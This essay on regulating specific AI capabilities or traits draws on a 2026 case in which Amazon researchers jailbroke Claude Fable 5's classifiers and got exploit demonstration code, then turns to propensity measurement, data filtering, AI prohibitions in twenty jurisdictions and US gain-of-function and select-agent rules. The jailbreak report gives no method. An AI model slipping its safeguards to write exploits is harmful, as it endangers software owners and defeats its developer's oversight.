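# Can regulators ban specific AI capabilities or traits rather than whole systems?

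## What it means to ban a trait

A trait ban forbids making, having or supplying something because of one named property, and leaves other things of the same kind legal. The early examples came from biology, where governments have, for instance, restricted experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous without outlawing virology. Some legislators and campaigners now want similar rules for artificial intelligence, such as bans on systems that can copy themselves or make sexual images of real people.

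Banning a single trait is attractive because a general-purpose AI model has many uses. Its developer trains one enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the resulting model can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Outlawing the whole model to prevent one harm would also end those uses. It is less clear whether a regulator can remove the harm and keep the rest, and a model from the summer of 2026 illustrates the difficulty.

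### Six targets for a rule

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and redirect them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which has the same parameters but fewer restrictions on cyber work. Anthropic was among those worried that the model is extremely good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. A legislator with the same worry could target any of six things.

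| Target of the rule | What it could forbid here | What it would leave legal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Supplying any model as powerful as Fable 5 | Weaker models |
| Use | Breaking into someone else's computer with the model's help | Owning and selling the model, and every other use of it |
| Output | Supplying a model that hands its users working attack code | The underlying skill, so long as something keeps the code from getting out |
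| Capability | Releasing a model able to turn unknown software flaws into attacks | A model without that skill, however powerful otherwise |
| Propensity | Releasing a model that tends to deceive its users or break into systems unasked | An equally skilled model that behaves |
| Input | Training on collections of attack code, or with more than a set amount of computing power | Any ability the model picks up by another route |

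Strictly speaking, only the capability and propensity rules ban traits, because they apply to the model's own characteristics regardless of how anyone uses it. An output rule comes close, but a supplier can comply by blocking the output without removing the underlying ability. An input rule uses an easily measured proxy for the trait.

The US government's response came closest to a whole-system ban. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to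 Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details, and that new releases would halt across the industry if recalling a whole product over one narrow finding became the general standard.

The finding came from researchers at Amazon, who got round Fable 5's safeguards with a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its restrictions. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to demonstrate an attack on one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The explanation of what went wrong comes from Anthropic, which had a product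 to defend. But whether or not that explanation is right, concern about one capability made all the model's other capabilities unavailable for more than two weeks.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when someone tries hard to get it to. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks.

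A propensity is something a system tends to do in ordinary use, such as deceiving the user, whether or not anyone asks for it. Anthropic's automated assessment for deception, cooperation with misuse and similar behaviour found a low level in Mythos 5, about the same as in Opus 4.8. Skill at cyberattack rose steeply between the two models, which shows that a capability can grow while the measured tendency to misbehave hardly changes.

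The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which binds only the companies that sign it, already distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, or what it tends to do, and directs developers to consider both. The law firm BCLP lists offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight among the code's examples of capabilities, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias among its examples of propensities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact.

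Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes most existing indicators for only averaging a bias over many answers, and proposes a formal model instead. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the task's difficulty, so more ability never lowers it. The new model gives a propensity two such curves, one rising and one falling, and success is likely only in the band between them. For example, a model with too little caution does damage, but one with too much is useless. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses this approach to build test questions, each with a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3.

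A lawmaker who bans a propensity may therefore need to set both a minimum and a maximum, whereas a ban on a capability needs only a maximum. Worse, the battery's designers move a model along their scale by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive. If these instructions can shift the tendency, the lawmaker has to specify under which instructions the ban applies and who is responsible for them.

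Capabilities are also hard to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A capability ban applies to competence, but testers observe only performance, so enforcement depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do.

### Skills that come in a bundle

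Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Those improvements also made the model better at repairing flaws. A security team has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often has to prove that an attacker could exploit it.

Biology has the same overlap. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company also warned that the same capability could let malicious users design dangerous viruses. It adopted a remedy that it admitted was crude. For the time being, Fable 5 would pass most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker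 model.

This is the main reason to doubt that trait bans can be as narrow as they sound. A law against models that can attack software may in practice prohibit any model that is very good at software. The overlap between harmful and useful skills varies, though. An image generator can presumably lose the ability to make sexual images of children and still make landscapes almost as well. How much useful skill a ban would remove has to be assessed separately for each trait.

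### Lacking an ability, or having it blocked

If a statute forbade supplying a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks, Fable 5's compliance would depend on whether the law meant the product or its parameters. On tests of skills such as developing attacks, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept handing the work over to that model. Fable 5 therefore lacks the skill as a product, even though its parameters have every capability Mythos 5 has. A drafter who writes "capable of" without specifying which of these the law means leaves the central question to a court.

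Even the weaker model's lack of ability depends heavily on where "high-risk" begins. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained the arrangement by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that had alarmed the government. Anthropic says those flaws were minor and finding them was routine work, which may well be true.

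A good block may be enough for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can watch for jailbreaks, retrain the classifiers and cut off abusers. Anthropic's product page for the successor on sale in late 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes much the same arrangement, with looser safeguards for security and life-science teams that pass a check.

Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can choose not to run the classifier and can train the model to stop refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading irreversibly once the weights are released, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. For these models, a ban on a capability means much more if the model lacks the capability than if safeguards only block its use.

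One way developers try to keep an ability from forming at all is to leave the relevant material out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the approach on small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters. It filtered out text relevant to biological threats, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and then tried to teach the models that knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

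The other way is to steer the dangerous knowledge into a reserved part of the parameters during training, then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that one training run can then yield two models, one with the ability and one without, which is nearly what a trait ban would require. The evidence is limited so far, because the experiments removed Spanish, or biology learned from Wikipedia, and the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills. The researchers also expect that an attacker could supply the missing facts in a prompt.

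Whether an ability counts as absent therefore depends on how much effort it would take to restore it. A determined state could train a model on far more than 300 million tokens to do so. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering the safer option at present but hard to get right for dual-use information. Filtering also suits knowledge better than skill. If attack skill grows out of general competence at code, there may be no specific documents to leave out.

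### Three questions

Whether a trait ban can work comes down to three questions.

1. Can a drafter define the trait so that two competent readers agree on what the rule covers?
2. Can a test show that the trait is present, or that it is absent?
3. Can someone with the power to act find a breach and stop it?

Defining the trait was a problem in the Fable 5 affair. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, and treats searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous because defenders do it every day. It also conceded that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and proposed scoring each one partly by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. The Amazon finding hardly counts by that measure, but it does count if the trait is simply "can write code that exploits a flaw", a definition that also covers nearly every model on the market.

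An outside bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens a whole class of harmful behaviour, but a narrow jailbreak surfaced within days of release. Stopping the model was easy by comparison. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have shut the model down.

### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

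Most existing law avoids these difficulties by forbidding something other than a capability or trait. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers worked from statutes, guidance, strategies and bills, with AI help for much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results. The researchers classified each prohibition by its target. A capability prohibition concerns what a system can do regardless of use, a use prohibition concerns an application regardless of capability, and an outcome prohibition concerns a harmful result regardless of intent.

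Of 127 prohibitions, 90 address a use (what people do with AI), 24 a capability (what AI can do) and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates.

These figures come from a selected sample that excludes the United States, China and all defence matters. They count sections of text, so longer instruments count for more. The classification also has no separate category for propensities. Still, the lean towards regulating use is unsurprising, since legislatures mostly regulate the conduct of people and companies. Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions were most concentrated in areas where existing criminal or online-safety law provided a way to introduce them.

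What a law bans determines when it can be enforced. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use or an outcome only after someone has misbehaved or the harm has happened. Waiting may be tolerable for a fraud that a court can punish and partly put right. It isn't for a weapon capable of mass casualties, which is why campaigns such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines concentrate on capabilities. Legislation has not followed. The mapping contains only one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability.

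The existing capability rules are hard to test against. None of the 127 prohibitions states a threshold, the level of ability at which it takes effect, so a tester would not know what result counts as a breach. The rules also differ in both wording and substance. On the risk of losing control of an AI system, Emirati ethics texts rule out machines that autonomously hurt or deceive people, New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a kill switch, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU code sets out a process for deciding not to proceed. A developer could satisfy one of these and fail another with the same model.

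Enforcement is the weakest part of these prohibitions. About 56% do not specify who would detect a breach, and most of the others leave the regulated company to monitor itself. Absolute bans are worse than conditional ones in this respect, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans specify no means of detection. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

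## Gain-of-function research: from a 2014 funding pause to a 2026 funding ban

Since 2012, American officials have been trying to regulate one dangerous kind of pathogen research without restricting the rest of microbiology. *Fauci hearing fact-check* (Gounder, 2026) reports that they have rewritten the definition six times in thirteen years, using four technical terms. Each version had to describe a dangerous trait in an organism that, in most cases, nobody had made yet. The latest version, dated 20 July 2026, ends federal funding for the research.

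### A phrase that covers too much

Gain-of-function research changes an organism to do something new or do something better. In an official FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) defined gain of function as "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". Taken literally, this definition includes microbes that make human insulin and crops that resist pests, which *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* gives as examples of highly beneficial work.

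The dispute concerns a much smaller set of experiments, which make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. It began in late 2011, when a federal advisory board read two unpublished papers about a lethal bird flu. The researchers had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu scientists use as stand-ins for people. Defenders of the work wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic strain naturally, and what warning signs to look for. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the papers to make the virus. The United States had no general policy for such research at the time, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

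The first policy, from March 2012, used two lists, one of 15 pathogens and toxins and one of seven worrying experimental effects. A project got extra scrutiny only if it matched an entry on both. A 2013 framework set stricter criteria for bird flu, including a requirement that the virus researchers wanted to make could also evolve naturally. Epstein considers this the most important criterion. A pathogen that would never arise naturally threatens the public only if it escapes or someone steals it, so studying it protects hardly anyone.

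Officials began calling these experiments "gain-of-function" at about the same time. Epstein writes that the term's ambiguity "would complicate U.S. policy and public debate for the next decade".

### 2014: three viruses and two properties

In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with a deadly one. None of these lapses involved enhanced pathogens, but the White House responded in October by pausing new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects "reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). Work on natural strains could continue unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The head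 of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

It was easy to tell whether a project used influenza, but harder to tell whether it was "reasonably anticipated" to make the virus more dangerous. Viruses mutate all the time, and according to Scientific American, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall complained that nobody could easily say how much deliberate mutation would meet that standard. Officials decided grant by grant, in discussions with the researchers.

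The pause also affected work that few people would call reckless. GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported that it affected efforts to develop a small-animal model of MERS, a disease that had recently emerged. The pause's wording applied to all mammals, including laboratory animals.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might be affected, a number that could change according to the official answers. It asked the scientists in charge to assess whether the pause applied to their projects. Work under contract stopped, but scientists with existing grants were only asked to stop voluntarily. Gounder reports that the Congressional Research Service later started from 36 initial projects and "was unable to identify with certainty" which of them NIH had ultimately paused.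 Any figure for how many NIH then exempted is therefore also uncertain.

The government had planned to finish its review within a year, but it lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when it had lasted more than three years.

### 2017: two conditions and four projects

The framework that replaced the pause covered "potential pandemic pathogens", which it defined by their traits rather than by naming viruses. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes the definition, which required that a pathogen be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. The framework applied only if a laboratory had enhanced the pathogen, so it never covered natural viruses, however dangerous. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), one level above the agency that wanted to fund the work, reviewed research that qualified.

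GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that NIH had referred only four projects for departmental review by July 2025. Three went ahead after changes, and one got no funding. For rough comparison, NIH was supporting 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins covered by the separate dual-use policies.

One possible reason is that the definition was too narrow. The government's biosecurity advisory board thought so in January 2023, according to Gounder. It recommended covering pathogens that were "moderately or highly" transmissible or virulent, rather than requiring both properties, and ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

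Critics suspected the funders instead. An article in Reason (2025) argued that the departmental panel should have reviewed experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology but never did. NIH said the technical definition excluded that work. It may well have been gain-of-function research in the everyday sense, and much of the public quarrel since then has been between people using different definitions. The Reason article also claimed that the panel let nearly everything through unmodified, but GAO's figures contradict this.

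The count of four also leaves out any research that changed before it reached the panel. GAO describes a committee at one NIH institute that let applicants modify or remove the work that would trigger a departmental review. If scientists dropped the riskiest part of a project to avoid that review, the rule still had some effect.

### 2024 and 2025: a new name, then the old one

The Biden administration adopted the board's advice in May 2024. Its policy used the term "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because "gain of function" was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the text was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, and gave it an A minus. But Gillum and Vogel heard more criticism at a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers,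 compliance staff and researchers who would have had to apply the policy. The participants described its language as ambiguous and complained that the government had given them no guidance they could act on.

Nobody found out who was right, because on 5 May 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump replaced it with Executive Order 14292. The order brought back the older term "gain-of-function research" and put "dangerous" in front of it. NIH's notice implementing the order defined this as research that works on a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility" (reproduced in the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination*, 2025). That sentence names no pathogen and sets no minimum level of danger.

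NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so experts do not usually regard it as a likely source of a dangerous epidemic. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people produce against lethal viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

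### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The order called for a permanent policy by 2 September 2025. It arrived more than ten months late, as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research starts from seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent's harmful consequences worse, which includes creating "mirror organisms", so far hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
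2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

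"Biological agent" means almost any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, and some that only spoil food or equipment. On its own, the list of outcomes would therefore cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology. The policy narrows it by also requiring that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

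The policy then sorts projects into two tiers. The government will not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. It may fund research that "could potentially result in" one, but only after a new independent body has reviewed the project to make sure it does not belong in the prohibited tier.

The line between the two tiers therefore depends on the difference between a substantial risk and a potential result, but the policy never defines "substantial risk". It does define "has the potential" to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This helps a little, but it gives no number, and neither tier's definition uses the phrase "has the potential". The drafters presumably meant the phrase to set the minimum for the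 lower tier.

The policy is also inconsistent about whether its ban is absolute. Its opening page says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition requires officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the negative consequences. An agency can ask for a faster review in an emergency, but the policy, unlike the 2014 pause, has no waiver for prohibited work.

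The change is only partly the shift from lists to risk that the drafters describe. The 2024 policy had already replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). The 2012 policy also listed seven experimental effects, at least two of which reappear almost word for word among the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. In effect, the government has kept the list of feared effects and dropped the list of pathogens that used to confine it, so whether research is covered now depends on a judgement about its consequences rather than on the name of the pathogen. The separate legal list of "select agents" remains in force.

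### One proposal under four rules

Suppose a university team applies for a grant to study a common germ that causes a mild, treatable illness. The vaccine against it is becoming less effective, and the team wants to find out why. It plans to work with laboratory variants of the germ, a few of which might resist the vaccine better than any variant now circulating.

| Rule | Does it cover the proposal? | Why |
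|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | No | The germ is not influenza, SARS or MERS |
| 2017 framework | No | A germ that causes mild illness is not "highly virulent" |
| 2024 policy | Perhaps | The policy covered work that undermines existing immunity, but only for pathogens with pandemic potential |
| 2026 policy | Depends on the reader | The work matches an outcome, and the rest is a matter of judgement |

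Under the 2026 policy, the proposal clearly touches the second outcome, the effectiveness of a vaccine. It is arguable whether the team "seeks" that outcome, because it wants an explanation but also intends to make variants that may escape the vaccine. A lenient reader would call the escape a by-product and ask how likely it is. One expert might think it highly unlikely, and another might put the chance at one in ten, which is surely non-trivial and could be substantial.

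The illness is mild today. If a resistant variant escaped and the vaccine stopped working across the country, the consequences might range from hospitals full of frail patients to almost no change in admissions. The footnote on benefits counts in favor of the research, since the results could lead to a better vaccine.

Careful readers could cite the same text to conclude that the policy does not apply to a proposal, that the proposal should go to the review body, or that it should be rejected outright. The wording does settle extreme cases, such as a project that set out to make a lethal animal virus spread among people, which would be rejected under any reading. But the tuberculosis suspensions suggest that many less extreme cases are open to dispute. A study of drug resistance in tuberculosis would match the policy's third outcome, so its funding would depend entirely on what an official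 thinks might happen to society.

### Judging an experiment before anyone has done it

The prohibition's three criteria call for different kinds of evidence. A reviewer can check the proposal for what a project "seeks", but has to predict whether it poses a "substantial risk". The reviewer can tell what it "achieves" only after the organism exists.

The weak point of the new policy is forecasting, because scientists do experiments to find out things they can't predict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, makes this objection in the Science report that Huxiu translated. Epstein records that Scientists for Science, a group that included the leaders of both ferret studies, had already argued in 2014 that unexpected results make the risks and benefits of such research hard to assess accurately.

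The policy requires researchers to keep evaluating their work for unexpected results. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This is sensible, but a scientist can lose funding for failing to "recognize and report" an unanticipated result, and recognising one means applying a definition that experts interpret differently.

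A ban on creating a dangerous AI capability would run into the same problem. Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged without explicit training, so a regulator who read its training plan might have found nothing to object to.

### Signed statements and the threat of lost funding

The 2026 policy is a condition of federal funding. Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must decide whether the project falls into either tier and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The funding agency then checks the attestations and looks for misclassified projects.

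Each year, the new review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that the policy's restrictions do not apply to their work. Because the policy's wording is "may" and "up to", the body could comply without auditing any. The policy does not mention laboratory inspections, so the main risk to a researcher who lied consistently on paper would be exposure by colleagues.

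The policy's penalties are stricter than its compliance checks. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. Grant recipients must accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money with false statements. These penalties probably deter a university that depends on federal grants more than a modest fine would.

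The prohibition covers federally funded research, so it deters only those who want that funding. According to the policy, stopping the rest will take further action by Congress. Epstein had made a similar point about the 2024 policy, though he thought new regulations under existing law might also be enough. In the meantime, a company that has never taken a federal grant can continue such research without breaching the policy.

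The government has some indirect influence. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, against the definitions and report the matching projects each year. Other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, but are warned that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for funding. Bloomfield described the 2025 order as an attempt to use NIH's $48 billion annual budget to reshape what scientists study even with their own money.

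The ban also exempts purely computational research, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a listed foreign institution or a laboratory in a listed country. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the thing designed. The 2014 pause treated modelling studies similarly. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the administration chose to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than bar funding for it. The exemption for computational research is hard to reconcile with the policy's inclusion of an "information hazard" among the possible negative consequences, since a design for a more dangerous pathogen would seem to be one.

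### The objections, and the government's defence

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected to the combination of broad definitions and high penalties, and called the difference between the two tiers "ambiguous as written". If scientists cannot tell where the line is, and crossing it could cost their university its grants, they will probably avoid research anywhere near it. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

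Gronvall went further, saying that the policy was meant to chill all infectious-disease research (quoted in Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Lipsitch told Reardon that officials might apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is harder to dismiss than Gronvall's because he has campaigned for stricter controls and had praised the previous policy for its clarity.

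The 2026 policy replaces several policies with one, but its undefined "substantial risk" of "significant negative societal consequences" is about as subjective as the standards it replaced, and more subjective than the 2014 list of three viruses. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the preparedness office in HHS, nevertheless describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" in place of several "complex and subjective" ones.

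Its defenders have a stronger case on independence. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be grading their own work, according to Huxiu. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant interviewed in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. Independence is a fair answer, because under the 2017 framework funding agencies decided which projects deserved a higher review, and in more than seven years they found four. The new body must also report publicly on its recommendations each year, so its decisions could eventually give researchers the examples that the definitions lack.

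ASM also warned that the ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. ASPR replied that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures, and is not intended to impede basic research. This reply applies more clearly to vaccine development than to the earlier studies that might show which vaccine to make.

It is not clear how much those studies contribute. GAO interviewed eight experts, chosen for their range of views. Seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. It is also unclear whether the research has caused harm. GAO reviewed the literature and found no outbreak that had definitively come from such research, although one of the eight experts considered it proven "beyond a reasonable doubt" that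 Covid-19 did. Support for the ban therefore depends mostly on how much weight a person gives to a small chance of a pandemic, and the possibility of millions of deaths makes the ban's vague definition easier to accept.

### What agencies have issued since July 2026

The ban's deadlines for guidance are not quite consistent. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, and another gives department heads 180 days to issue their own. The review body was due within 90 days, which means 18 October counting from the date on the policy, or 26 October counting from its release. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, adopted the 120-day period, so NIH's guidance was due in the second half of November.

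By early December 2026, none of the guidance, the membership of the review body, or the list of foreign entities of concern appeared to be public. NIH published a draft biosafety policy on 19 August, for comment until 19 October. The draft would extend NIH's nearly 50-year-old guidelines on altered genetic material to all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk work (NIH, 2026). But it covers how laboratories work safely and does not explain how to apply the new prohibition.

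The delay prolongs the suspension that Trump ordered in 2025, which continues until the guidance and the review body are both in place. NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still lists all the flagged research as paused. The tuberculosis projects can't get the independent review that might release them until that review is set up.

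## Select agents: regulating pathogens by list

The select agent regulations are a separate set of American rules that apply to everyone, including companies that pay for their own research, whereas the 2026 funding ban applies only to people who want federal money. The regulations cover a list of named pathogens and toxins, which had just under 70 entries at the end of 2024. The list includes anthrax, smallpox, Ebola, ricin and several diseases of crops and livestock.

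The regulations let a laboratory keep any listed agent if it registers with the government and accepts inspections. Anyone else who keeps one risks prison, so the list amounts to a ban on possession for people outside the system. It uses an organism's name as a proxy for its danger.

### How the list works

Congress created the system in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, the year after the anthrax letter attacks. The act requires the Department of Health and Human Services to list agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and to review the list at least every two years. The department must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else it thinks appropriate, according to the Federal Register notice *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents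 and Toxins* (2024). The Department of Agriculture keeps a parallel list of threats to animals and plants (APHIS, *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024*, 2024).

Most of these criteria are traits, so officials have to judge how dangerous an organism is. But they make that judgement once, before adding the organism to the list, and can take years over it. After that, an inspector mainly has to establish which organism a lab has.

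The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department's inspection service, APHIS, enforce both lists through the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory applies by naming the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which typically lasts three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone who wants access, and the programme turns away people with serious criminal convictions, among others. A laboratory also needs permission to transfer or import an agent, and must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

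Three kinds of experiment need separate approval even at a registered laboratory. The first is deliberately making a listed agent resistant to a drug, if the agent is not known to become resistant naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The second is making genetic material for toxins above a stated level of lethality, which only botulinum toxin currently reaches. The third, which CDC added in 2021, is making hybrids of two SARS viruses. The lethality level is a numerical threshold, and none of the 127 AI prohibitions in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping has one.

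Breaking the rules can bring fines and up to ten years in prison, according to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). Officials usually have milder options. The Federal Select Agent Program can suspend or revoke a registration or refer the case for a civil fine, and its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* grades violations as low, moderate or serious.

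### A year of inspections

The newest annual report on the CDC page *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* came out in September 2025 and covers 2024. At the end of that year, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had permission to handle select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections, some of them unannounced. It suspended or revoked no registrations, but it referred one organisation for a possible fine over its inventory and records and told the FBI about 14 security matters. Nobody reported a theft, though nine of those matters concerned missing agents. In one case the laboratory involved later recovered the agent, and the other eight resulted from record-keeping problems.

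The Federal Select Agent Program concludes that most registered laboratories comply. Its inspectors visit the laboratories and compare what they find with the inventory, so it has better evidence of compliance than the funding agencies will have under the 2026 policy, which relies on signed statements. More recent figures cover only the number and timing of inspection reports. The programme issued 164 final reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

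These checks make registration slow for new applicants. The programme approved seven new registrations in 2024, and one of the applicants had been waiting since 2019.

Laboratories also reported 273 "releases", a category that includes spills, needlestick injuries and other possible exposures of staff. None made anyone ill. But 190 of the reports came from unregistered laboratories, as did 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories don't need to register to test a patient's sample. If they find a select agent, they must report it and then either register, pass it to a registered laboratory or destroy it. The precautions required for a listed agent start only once someone has identified the organism, and by then staff may have handled the sample at an open bench for days.

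The same weakness affects old stocks. The forgotten smallpox vials found in 2014 contained one of the most tightly controlled agents on the list, but inspectors are unlikely to find forgotten stocks by checking an inventory.

### Danger without the name

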